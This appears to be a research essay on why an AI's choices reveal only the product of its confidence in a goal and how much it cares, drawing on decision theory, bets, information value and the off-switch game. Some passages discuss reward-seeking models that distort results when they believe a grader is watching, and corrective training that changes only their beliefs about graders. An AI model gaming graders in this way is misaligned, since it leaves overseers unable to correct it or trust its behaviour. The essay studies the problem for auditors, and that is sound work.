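# Can behavioural tests tell an AI's confidence in a goal from how much it cares?

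## Confidence in a goal and the weight it carries

Revealed preference means inferring what an agent wants from what it chooses. Economists use it to study shoppers and investors, and researchers now use it to infer a language model's goals from what it does across many situations. This is harder when the agent is uncertain, because its choices then depend both on how likely it thinks a goal is to be right or achievable and on how much the goal matters to it. An agent that is confident in a goal but cares little about it can make the same choice as one that has little confidence in the goal but cares a lot.

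The forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* illustrates this with two invented billionaires, April and Autumn. Both start out giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. Each thinks that research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) has a 0.001% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The expected value is therefore 100,000 lives, which is less than they expect from bed nets. Later both switch to funding alignment. April now thinks the chance of success is 10%. Autumn still thinks it is 0.001%, but she now accepts moral arguments for caring about the very long-term future and values success at 100 trillion lives. Either change raises the expected value to 1 billion lives. The two make the same grants, so someone who saw only the grants couldn't tell whether a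 donor had changed her estimate of the odds or her moral views.

Another character in the post, Bart, buys bonds and avoids stocks. Perhaps the money is his retirement fund and losing it would hurt him badly. Or perhaps he grew up during a financial crash and thinks losses are more likely than they are. His portfolio is consistent with both explanations. Professional traders often price products as if losses were more probable than they believe, because an inflated probability can stand in for a dislike of loss and makes the mathematics easier.

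### Credence, weight and expected utility

An agent's *credence* in a claim is how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that the claim is true. The claim may concern a fact (this research will work) or a value (the distant future matters as much as the present). The *weight* of a value is how much it counts for the agent if that value is right. For a claim about a fact, the weight is how much is at stake if the claim is true. April ends up with a credence of 0.1 and a weight of 10 billion lives, and Autumn with a credence of 0.00001 and a weight of 100 trillion.

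Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, combines the two by multiplying them. For each option, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's utility (a number for how strong the reasons are to bring it about) by its probability, and adds up the results. It picks the option with the largest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0, and drug A has 90. So Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that one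 of the others would do more good.

*Effective weight* is credence multiplied by weight. It is the quantity that enters the sum, and for April and Autumn it is 1 billion lives.

A quantity is *identifiable* if no two different values of it predict the same observations. The donors' grants rule out many effective weights. For example, a donor whose effective weight on alignment was 100,000 lives would have kept funding bed nets. But credences of 0.1 and 0.00001 predict the same grants when the weights differ enough to compensate, so the credence is not identifiable from these grants or from more of the same kind.

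A quantity can also be identifiable in principle but very hard to estimate. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how language models decide, tests whether a statistical model can recover known beliefs and utilities from choices under uncertainty. The estimates of both had wide margins of error, and their errors were correlated, because a shift in beliefs with a compensating shift in utilities barely changed the predicted choices. The study does not claim that the two are strictly unidentifiable in its model, only that choices under uncertainty carry little information for separating them.

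### Doubt about values and doubt about facts

Jill is unsure about a fact. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) pairs a near copy of her case with one in which the doctor, Susan, knows all the relevant facts. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50, or Charlotte to 100. Half each would bring both to 49. Susan is certain that welfare adds up, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Giving everything to Anne scores 50 on either view. Giving everything to Charlotte scores 0 or 100, an average of 50. Splitting the vial scores 49 or 98, an average of 73.5. So Susan should split it, and the calculation has the same form as Jill's.

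MacAskill and colleagues argue for treating factual and moral doubt alike, using the case of Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, in the moral sense of the word, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, Sophie might have to devote a lot of resources to finding out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre.

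It seems reasonable to give moral claims probabilities between 0 and 1, even if any moral truths there are hold necessarily. Mathematical truths also hold necessarily, and people can still be uncertain about them. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π, for example, should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is a 7.

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject the parallel. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth and her beliefs about facts, not on her beliefs about morality. Even if they are right about how agents should choose, an observer faces the difficulty whenever an agent does choose by multiplying.

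Animal welfare research multiplies confidence by weight, and the product loses information about both. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* compares how intense an animal's best and worst experiences can be with how intense a human's can be. The middle estimate for chickens is 0.332. That figure already includes a discount for the chance that chickens feel nothing at all, so it is an effective weight. In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the technical document behind the estimates, Duffy explains that 10,000 simulated welfare ranges for each animal, all assuming the animal is sentient, were multiplied one by one by 10,000 simulated probabilities that it is. In one version of the results, chickens average 0.326 and octopuses 0.349, while their average probabilities of sentience are 0.876 and 0.783. The octopus is less likely to feel anything but has, roughly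 speaking, the larger range if it does, and the combined figures don't show this difference. Rethink Priorities advise readers who disagree about sentience to go back to the estimate that assumes it and apply their own probability, which they can't do with the product alone.

For AI systems, the fact in doubt is often whether anyone is checking. A *grader* is the process that scores a model's outputs, in training or in a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use the term *reward-seeker* for a model that lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A footnote adds that such a model can be wrong about whether a grader is present. One reward-seeker might be nearly sure that a grader is present and care moderately about scoring well, while another thinks a grader is unlikely but cares enormously. The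 two may distort results to score well equally often, for the same reason that April and Autumn fund the same research.

All this assumes that a language model has something worth calling a credence, and there is now decent evidence that capable models do for questions of fact. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested models on 500 cases in three settings: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Each model received 16 differently worded requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The study then tested whether a single hidden number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the answers. For highly capable models it largely could. A number inferred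 from one group of answers ranked the remaining ones correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse.

Those were all yes-or-no questions of fact. It is less clear whether models also have credences about values, but at least one developer is trying to produce them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have, asks for calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions. If Anthropic's training succeeds in this, Claude will be in Susan's position as well as Jill's.

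### Agents A and B

Suppose there are only two possible values, V and its rival U, and exactly one of them is right. Some goods serve V and others serve U, and a good that serves one value is worth nothing if the other is right. There is also a *neutral good*, worth 1 per unit to the agent whichever value is right. Agent A is fairly sure of V and gives both values the same moderate weight. Agent B doubts V, but thinks that V matters a great deal if it is right.

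| | Credence in V | Weight of V | Effective weight of V | Credence in U | Weight of U | Effective weight of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 81 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Given a choice between one unit of V's good and eight units of the neutral good, both agents take V's good, since 8.1 is more than 8. If the offer rises to nine neutral units, both switch. Each would also give up one unit of V's good for ten units of U's, but not for eight. Rescaling, which raises a credence and cuts the matching utilities by the same factor, doesn't change any choice of this kind, so the two agents agree on all of them.

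Using the neutral good as a common unit for the two agents is an assumption that needs defending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea behind it the "common ground" approach to comparing moral theories. If someone is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does too, it is natural to treat a unit of welfare as worth the same whether or not beauty has value, and to measure beauty against it. The approach works for theories that overlap in this way. It is not obvious how to apply it to a pair like utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, which may share no good that can be measured on the same scale in both.

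The example also depends on A and B being agents that multiply confidence by weight. Under an alternative rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, an agent follows only the moral theory it finds most credible. A would then always serve V and B would always serve U, so a single choice between the two goods would distinguish them. But the rule ignores how much is at stake, and its advice can depend on how finely one divides theories. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a person with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival acts as a utilitarian. Then she notices that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. She now has to follow the rival, even though both versions agree about the choice in front of her. A sensible agent would probably not choose this way, so an auditor (someone whose job is to find out what a model's goals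 are) cannot rely on the rule to distinguish A from B.

### Why an auditor wants the two apart

Even if A and B make the same choices now, it matters which of them one has, because they may choose differently as they learn. The same evidence moves a high credence and a low one by different amounts. A comment under the post about April and Autumn gives figures for a business founder. A 10% chance of making $9 billion and a 90% chance of making $1 billion have the same expected profit, $900 million. Suppose the founder then gets news that is twice as likely if the business is going to succeed as if it is going to fail. The 10% chance rises to about 18%, which nearly doubles the expected profit, while the 90% chance rises only to about 95%. A founder who had swapped the first description for the second because it felt more comfortable would have made the right decisions until the news arrived,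 but would then badly undervalue the company.

The difference between confidence and weight also matters when someone wants to correct an agent's behaviour. If Bart has the odds wrong, someone can show him the historical record of stock returns. If he is protecting his pension, he has made no mistake, and the record will not change his choice, nor should it. Similarly, a good argument against giving the far future so much importance would persuade Autumn to go back to funding bed nets but would not change April's giving. Suppose a developer decides that V has too much influence on its model. If the model is like A, it is likely overconfident in V, and the developer should look at what made it so sure. A model like B already doubts V, and its problem is the weight of 81. Lowering its credence further would leave that weight in place, so V could dominate again if the credence ever recovered.

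This is a practical worry in training, because correcting a model's bad behaviour does not show the developer what the correction changed. A reward-seeking model and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically wherever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues point out that training against a reward-seeker's misbehaviour may change only its beliefs about what earns reward in those particular settings, not its preferences. The improvement would then carry over poorly to other settings. They cite preliminary support from Schoen and colleagues, who found in 2025 that their alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

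## Why choices reveal only the product of the two

Agents A and B agree whenever they choose between goods that they would receive whichever value is right. An observer can also offer them a ticket that pays one unit of the neutral good if V is right and nothing if U is right. A has a credence of 0.9 in V, so the ticket is worth 0.9 to A. To B it is worth only 0.1. If the observer offers half a neutral unit for certain in exchange, B will accept and A will refuse. (It is unclear how anyone would settle such a ticket when V is a moral claim, but suppose someone could.)

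The price of a betting ticket that pays in the neutral good gives the agent's credence only if that good is worth the same to the agent whichever value is right, and the agent's choices cannot show that it is.

### The rescaling theorem

Decision theorists call options like these *acts*. An act lists what the agent gets in each possible *state*, where a state is one way things might be, such as V being right. Let p(s) be the agent's credence in state s, and f(s) what the act f yields in that state. Let uₛ(x) be the utility of getting x when s is the true state. The subscript is there because the same thing can be worth more in one state than in another, as an umbrella is worth more if it rains. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*. The expected utility of f is

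EU(f) = Σₛ p(s) · uₛ(f(s)).

Suppose the agent gives every state some credence. Now pick any other credences q that add up to 1 and also give every state more than zero (theorists say that q has "full support"). In each state, multiply all the utilities by the old credence divided by the new one:

vₛ(x) = [p(s) / q(s)] · uₛ(x).

An agent with credences q and utilities v assigns to f an expected utility of

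Σₛ q(s) · vₛ(f(s)) = Σₛ q(s) · [p(s) / q(s)] · uₛ(f(s)) = Σₛ p(s) · uₛ(f(s)).

The q(s) cancels, and every act has the same expected utility as before. The two agents therefore rank all acts in the same order. Tsakas (2023) states the result in this form in *Belief identification by proxy* and points out that it holds even for an observer who knows the agent's complete ranking. Collecting more choices of the same kind does not help, because the complete ranking already includes them all.

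### Agent B′

To apply this to A, we replace its credences of 0.9 in V and 0.1 in U with B's, which are 0.1 and 0.9. We then multiply utilities in the state where V is right by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and utilities in the state where U is right by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. We call the result B′.

| | Agent A | Agent B′ | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in V | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight of V | 9 | 81 | 81 |
| Weight of U | 9 | 1 | 1 |
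| Neutral good, if V is right | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Neutral good, if U is right | 1 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Ticket for one neutral unit if V is right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

B′ has the same credences and weights as B. It differs only in valuing a unit of the "neutral" good at 9 if V is right and 1/9 if U is right. To B′, a neutral unit for certain is still worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1 and the ticket is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, the same values as for A. An observer who sees an agent refuse to trade the ticket for half a neutral unit can rule out B, but not B′.

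Another offer leads to the same result. Suppose the agent must choose between one unit of V's good and ten neutral units, both to be delivered only if V is right. Credence doesn't affect the choice, because both options pay off in the same state. B takes V's good, since 81 is more than 10. A takes the neutral units, since 9 is less than 10. B′ also takes the neutral units, since 81 is less than 90.

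B′ is quite a natural agent. Suppose the neutral good is money, and nine units of it will buy one unit of either V's good or U's good once the agent learns which value is right. An agent that gives V a weight of 81 and U a weight of 1 would then value a unit of money at 81/9 = 9 if V is right and at 1/9 if U is right, which makes it B′. A would value money at 1 in both cases. All-purpose resources such as money tend to be worth more when there is something important to spend them on, so they are not neutral for an agent like B′, even though they are the obvious things to pay an agent in.

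An observer cannot test neutrality directly. That would require finding out whether the agent would rather have a neutral unit in a world where V is right or in one where U is right, and nobody can give the agent a choice between those worlds. The nearest available choice is between a ticket that pays if V is right and one that pays if U is right, and A and B′ both value these at 0.9 and 0.1. According to Tsakas, whether an agent has a stake in which state is true depends on its preferences over states, which ordinary choices among acts do not reveal. An observer therefore has to assume neutrality and support that assumption with something other than the agent's choices.

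B′ is one of infinitely many such agents. A's choices also fit an agent with a credence of 0.5 in each value and weights of 16.2 on V and 1.8 on U. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, notes that we can describe everyone who fits the theory as having the same credences and differing only in their utilities, however differently they behave.

### Mr. Smith's bets

In January 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms are still the standard foundation for subjective probability. The letter, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* in a collection by the economist Jacques Drèze, contains a case that is now famous among decision theorists. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2017) develops it as follows. Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr.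 Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she would like to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist offers to find out by letting him bet on the outcome.

Suppose Mr. Smith thinks that his wife is equally likely to survive or die. If she dies, he will enjoy everything half as much, so a dollar will be worth half as much to him. A dollar that he wins only if she lives then contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to his expected utility, and a dollar that he wins only if she dies contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. He bets exactly like a man who values money equally in both cases and puts her chance of survival at two in three. If she uses his bets to decide about the operation, she will rely on a figure that is too optimistic, although he has not tried to mislead anyone.

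Tsakas's version has a man paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, who may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays out $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Buying it leaves her $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he does not. Let μ be her credence that he will recover, and let a dollar be worth γ₁ to her if he does and γ₂ if he does not. Her indifference means that

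μ · γ₁ · 10,000 = (1 − μ) · γ₂ · 90,000, so μ = 9γ₂ / (γ₁ + 9γ₂).

If money is worth the same to her in both states, her credence in his recovery is 0.90. But Tsakas supposes that she would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If a dollar is worth nine times as much to her when he recovers, the same indifference implies a credence of 0.50. If it is worth 81 times as much, her credence is 0.10. The last case matches B′, since odds of 1/9 multiplied by 81 give 9.

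An insurer need not care which of these is right, because they all predict the same purchases of insurance. It matters to anyone who wants her opinion of her husband's chances, or who wants to predict whether she will book a holiday for next summer. (Tsakas's own remedy adds a second uncertain event in which she has no stake once she knows whether he has recovered.)

Savage replied that such cases misdescribe what Mr. Smith stands to get. The outcome of a winning bet is not just $50 but "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed". If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities without any single outcome changing its value from state to state. Baccelli finds two faults with this. Savage's method needs the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and many of these now make no sense, such as one that gives Mr. Smith "$50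 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. The redescription also makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that money's value to people depends on their health. Savage seems to have felt some discomfort himself. In correspondence that Tsakas quotes, he called the problem serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

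### Savage's state-independent scale

Savage's theorem of 1954 seems to contradict the rescaling theorem, which rules out a unique probability. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, then there is a utility function u, the same in every state, and a unique probability p such that the agent ranks acts by their expected utility.

Two of the axioms, P3 and P4, are meant to keep the agent's tastes steady across states. Under P3, an agent that prefers one outcome to another must still prefer it when the choice matters only if a particular event happens (leaving aside events on which none of its choices depend). Under P4, the size of the prize must not change which event the agent would rather bet on.

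Some kinds of state-dependent utility do violate these axioms. In one of Baccelli's variations on the case, Mr. Smith would become more cautious if his wife died. A prize of x dollars has a utility of x if she lives and √x if she dies, and he again thinks both equally likely. Suppose he can bet either that she dies, or that she lives and a one-in-five draw also comes up. The first bet has a 50% chance of winning and the second 10%. With a prize of $100, the first has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he chooses the second. With a prize of $9, the expected utilities are 1.5 and 0.9, so he chooses the first. This violates P4, and an observer who saw both choices could detect the violation. In another variation, Mr. Smith would turn to prayer if she died and come to see money as a burden, which violates P3.

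The husband who would merely enjoy everything half as much violates none of Savage's axioms. He prefers more money to less in both states, and the size of the prize never changes which event he would rather bet on. Savage's theorem therefore applies to him, and it gives his wife a two in three chance of surviving. B′ has the same preferences as A, so it also satisfies the axioms whenever A does, and Savage's method assigns it a credence of 0.9 in V when its actual credence is 0.1.

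The two theorems are compatible because Savage's probability is unique only if u must be the same in every state. Without that condition, rescaling produces any number of other pairs of credences and utilities that fit the same preferences equally well. The axioms guarantee that an observer *can* put the agent's utilities on a state-independent scale, but not that this scale measures what the outcomes are really worth to the agent. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas 2021), ordinary choices can show whether any state-independent representation fits an agent, but not whether it is the agent's actual one. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli (2019) quotes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, calls state-independence a "convention" that the axioms do not imply.

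The convention was reasonable for its original purpose. According to Tsakas, early decision theorists wanted to predict choices and to show that subjective probability could be soundly defined, and any representation that fits the choices serves both aims. Applied researchers later wanted to know what people actually believe, and they used the same probability as if it measured those beliefs.

An older approach, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, has the same problem. Some of Ramsey's followers start by looking for an event with a probability of one half. They look for one where the agent always finds "x if it happens, y if not" as good as "y if it happens, x if not". But as Baccelli shows, this indifference also fits a credence of 1/3 in the event if every outcome is worth twice as much when it happens. Ramsey himself asked for an event that the agent does not care about for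 its own sake. That is closer to what the method needs, but it is again a condition on how the agent feels about states, which bets do not reveal.

### Bets in money, bets in euros

Statisticians reached the same conclusion in the late 1980s while trying to obtain probabilities from experts. Herman Rubin stated it in the title of a 1987 paper, *A Weak System of Axioms for "Rational" Behavior and the Nonseparability of Utility from Prior*. A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing the evidence.

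Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler looked at the practical side a year later, and Pennock and Wellman (2013) summarise their result in *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk*. The money bets someone accepts, or the prices at which she would buy or sell a lottery ticket, reveal her probability for an event multiplied by the value to her of an extra dollar if the event happens, rescaled so that the results for all the states add up to 1. They do not reveal the probability alone. Economists call the rescaled product the *risk-neutral probability*. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1% chance of a fire, and that a fire would leave her so much poorer that an extra dollar would be worth five times as much to her. Her small bets will look like those of someone who puts the chance at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99), or nearly 5%.

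The distortion can arise even if the homeowner values a given amount of wealth equally whether or not there is a fire, because a fire would change how much wealth she has. So an observer who offers bets in money needs to know both whether the agent's tastes are steady and what else the agent stands to gain or lose.

More careful methods of asking for probabilities have the same weakness. A *scoring rule* pays people according to how close their stated probability came to what happened, using a formula designed to make honesty pay best. Tsakas points out that such a rule is a menu of acts, one for each probability a person might report, so reporting a probability is still choosing an act. Some versions pay in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of money. This removes the need to know how the person feels about risk, but the prize must still be worth the same to them in every state. The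 husband in the example above would still report two in three.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the probabilities inferred from bets depend on the unit of payment. Baccelli gives a small example in their style, put here in terms of real currencies. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if a certain event happens and two dollars if it does not. An agent thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and values dollars equally either way. When bets pay in dollars, she values a ticket on the event and a ticket on its opposite equally, so an observer infers a probability of 1/2. When bets pay in euros, she values the ticket on the opposite twice as much, because its euros will be worth twice as many dollars. An observer who assumes that the euro has constant value therefore infers a probability of 1/3 for the event. Her bets satisfy Savage's axioms in both currencies.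 The two currencies cannot both have constant value, so at least one of the probabilities must be wrong, but an observer cannot tell which from her bets. Choosing a neutral good for A and B′ is the same kind of choice as choosing the currency. Seidenfeld and his co-authors concluded, in a passage that Baccelli quotes, that state-independent utility "cannot be explicated in the language of bets".

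All these results concern agents that maximise expected utility. Baccelli argues that, under some assumptions, agents that follow certain other decision rules can reveal more about their beliefs through their choices.

### What choices do fix

An observer who sees enough choices can still work out the product of credence and utility in each state, up to a common scale. For both A and B′, V has an effective weight of 8.1 and U has 0.9, and a neutral unit contributes 0.9 through the state where V is right and 0.1 through the state where U is right. Multiplying all four numbers by ten would change no choices, but changing only one of them would alter some choice. The observer can also use these products to predict how the agent will choose among any other acts.

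Some theorists propose treating the products as basic, without trying to divide them into belief and desire. Baccelli calls this a radical response, because it gives up on identifying beliefs and aims only to predict behaviour. That would be enough for an insurer, but not for Mr. Smith's wife, who wants to know her chances, or for a developer who has to correct a model.

Choices also determine how an agent compares things within a single state. If V is right, one unit of V's good is worth nine neutral units to A, and the same is true for B′, since 81 is nine times 9. Rescaling preserves the order of utility differences within each state and the agent's attitude to risk there. Baccelli concludes from this that choices essentially identify an agent's desires but leave its beliefs essentially unidentified. That seems right for most purposes in economics. An auditor, however, wants to know how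 much V matters if V is right *compared with* how much U matters if U is right. This is a comparison between states, and choices don't determine it any more than they determine the credences. The ratio is 1 to 1 for A and 81 to 1 for B′.

Choices among acts also don't show which state the agent would prefer to be true. Adding the same amount to every act's utility in one state raises the expected utility of all acts equally, so their ranking stays the same. Mr. Smith would make the same bets even if he hoped for his wife's death, as long as money would still be worth half as much to him afterwards.

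Finally, Mr. Smith might be so devastated by her death that nothing would matter to him any more. He would then pay nothing for a ticket that paid out only if she died, however large the prize. A man who was certain that she would survive would do the same. Theorists call a state *null* for an agent if what the agent would get in that state never affects its choices. Savage's method gives every null state a probability of zero, but Baccelli points out that a state may be null either because the agent gives it no credence or because nothing in it has any value to the agent. Seidenfeld and his co-authors had written that an agent's choices limit its possible credences only by fixing which states have zero probability. Baccelli shows that the limit is even weaker, because the agent must give some credence to any state that is not null, but its credence in a null state can be anything short of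 certainty.

An auditor faces a milder version of this problem with a model that never gives up anything for V's good. The model may be certain that V is wrong, or it may think V could well be right but give it no weight. If the model will give up something for a neutral unit that arrives only if V is right, it has some credence in V, even if the unit is not really neutral. If it won't give up anything for any good offered on that condition, both explanations remain possible.

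## Tests that use evidence, information, deference and bets

In most of the choices so far, agents A and B could not learn anything before acting. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out that such an agent behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of all the goals it thinks possible. Doubt about its goal starts to matter when the agent can find something out before it acts. An auditor might therefore hope to detect that doubt by giving the agent new evidence, selling it information, or letting it hand the decision to someone who knows better.

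### Evidence against V

Suppose both agents receive a signal, such as a strong argument against V, that is nine times as likely if U is right as if V is right. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, each agent divides its odds on V by nine. A's odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so its credence in V drops from 0.9 to 0.5. B's odds fall from 1:9 to 1:81, so its credence drops from 0.1 to 1/82, or about 0.012.

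| After the signal | Effective weight of V | Effective weight of U |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 |
| Agent B | 1/82 × 81 ≈ 0.99 | 81/82 × 1 ≈ 0.99 |

Before the signal, each agent valued one unit of V's good as much as nine units of U's. After it, each is indifferent between one unit of V's good and one of U's. Their credences have moved by very different amounts, but trades between the two values don't show this, because both agents started with a 9 to 1 ratio of effective weights and the signal divided it by nine for both. A signal of any other strength would also change both ratios by the same factor.

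Prices in the neutral good do differ. A now values a unit of V's good at 4.5 neutral units and B values it at about 0.99, both down from 8.1. If an observer offers two neutral units for it, B will accept and A will refuse. Evidence in V's favour would also separate them. A signal nine times as likely if V is right as if it is wrong would raise the price from 8.1 to about 8.9 for A and 40.5 for B. As such evidence accumulates, the price approaches the weight on V, which is 9 for A and 81 for B.

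But this doesn't work on B′, the agent that has B's credences and weights but makes all of A's choices, because a "neutral" unit is worth 9 to it if V is right and 1/9 if U is right. After the signal against V, a unit of V's good is worth 81/82 to B′, and a neutral unit is worth 1/82 × 9 + 81/82 × 1/9 = 18/82. B′ therefore values a unit of V's good at 81/18 = 4.5 neutral units, the same as A does. The signal makes V's good worth much less to B′, but it also makes neutral units worth less, since most of their value to B′ came from the possibility that V was right.

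Economists have also considered all the choices an agent would make if it held other credences, such as those it might reach after getting new information. Baccelli notes that even this richer data has proved insufficient to determine what the agent believes now.

### Paying to learn which value is right

An agent with no doubts has no reason to pay for information, so offering to sell it some seems to test directly for doubt. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that fits Savage's theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The evidence is worth something only if it might change what the agent does.

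Suppose the agent must choose between one unit of V's good and nine units of U's, and can first pay to learn which value is right. Without the information, both options are worth 8.1 to A, since 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and 0.1 × 9 × 9 = 8.1. With it, A would take V's good if V is right and U's goods if U is right, which is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 81 = 16.2. A would therefore pay up to 8.1 for the information. Both options are also worth 8.1 to B without the information, and B can expect 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 9 = 16.2 with it, so B would pay up to 8.1 too.

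Suppose the choice is now between one unit of V's good and 8.1 neutral units. Both agents are indifferent at first. They will take V's good if they learn that V is right, and the neutral units if they learn that U is right.

- For A, choosing after learning is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 8.91, so the information is worth 0.81.
- For B, it is worth 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 15.39, so the information is worth 7.29.

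The large gap comes from the agents' different credences in U. An agent that would otherwise have taken V's good gains nothing from the information if V is right. If U is right, it gets 8.1 neutral units instead of something worthless. The information is therefore worth exactly as much as a ticket that pays 8.1 neutral units if U is right, so dividing its price by 8.1 gives the agent's credence in U, which is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. This amounts to a bet in the neutral good, so it has the same weakness as the bets considered earlier. B′ would pay 0.81 for the information, like A.

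An agent's refusal to pay for information shows little on its own. Suppose the alternative to V's good is ten neutral units. A will take the neutral units even if it learns that V is right, because V's good would then be worth only 9 to it. A would therefore pay nothing for the information, although it has some doubt about V. B would pay 7.1 for the same information.

### Deferring to a human who knows

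In the off-switch game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her, x, may be positive or negative. The robot can take the action immediately, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

Suppose she knows x and chooses rationally. She will allow the action if x is positive and stop it if x is negative. The robot's incentive to defer, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two options. It works out as

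Δ = min{ P(x > 0) · E[x | x > 0], P(x < 0) · E[−x | x < 0] }.

The first term is the probability that the action is good multiplied by how good it would be, on average, if it is good. The second is the probability that it is bad multiplied by how bad it would be if it is bad. If the robot gives some credence to both possibilities, Δ is positive and the robot will wait, even if it is highly confident that the action is good. If it is certain either way, Δ is zero.

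Each term is a credence multiplied by a stake, so robots with different credences and stakes can have the same Δ. Suppose one robot gives its action a 0.1 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.9 chance of being worth −1. Acting immediately is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. Waiting is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, because the human will stop the action if it is bad. Δ is therefore 0.9. Another robot gives its action a 0.9 chance of being worth +10/9 and a 0.1 chance of being worth −9. Acting is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, waiting is worth 1, and Δ is again 0.9. The first robot thinks its action would probably do harm and the second thinks its action would probably help, but both would give up the same amount to keep their off switches working.

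The same thing happens with A and B. Suppose the action produces one unit of V's good and destroys one unit of U's, and the human knows which value is right. Each agent expects a gain of 8.1 from the possibility that V is right and a loss of 0.9 from the possibility that U is right, so Δ is 0.9 for both. Now suppose the action uses up five neutral units instead of destroying a unit of U's good. A's expected gain is 0.9 × (9 − 5) = 3.6 and its expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so Δ is 0.5. B's expected gain is 0.1 × (81 − 5) = 7.6 and its expected loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so Δ is 4.5. B would give up as many as 4.5 neutral units for the chance to defer, while A and B′ would give up only 0.5.

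*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality. The robot's choice then depends on only five statistics. An observer can learn about those statistics from the robot's choices, but can't distinguish between the many belief states that share them.

One version of the game separates the two robots, but it relies on a parameter that serves as a neutral good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/β)), where x is the action's utility and a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 3, Δ is about 0.49 for the robot that considers +10 and −1 possible and about 0.45 for the one that considers +10/9 and −9 possible. But β is itself an amount of utility, and the formula uses the same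 β whether the action is good or bad. If β varied between the two states in the same proportion as the utilities, the difference in Δ would disappear.

### What deference shows about doubt

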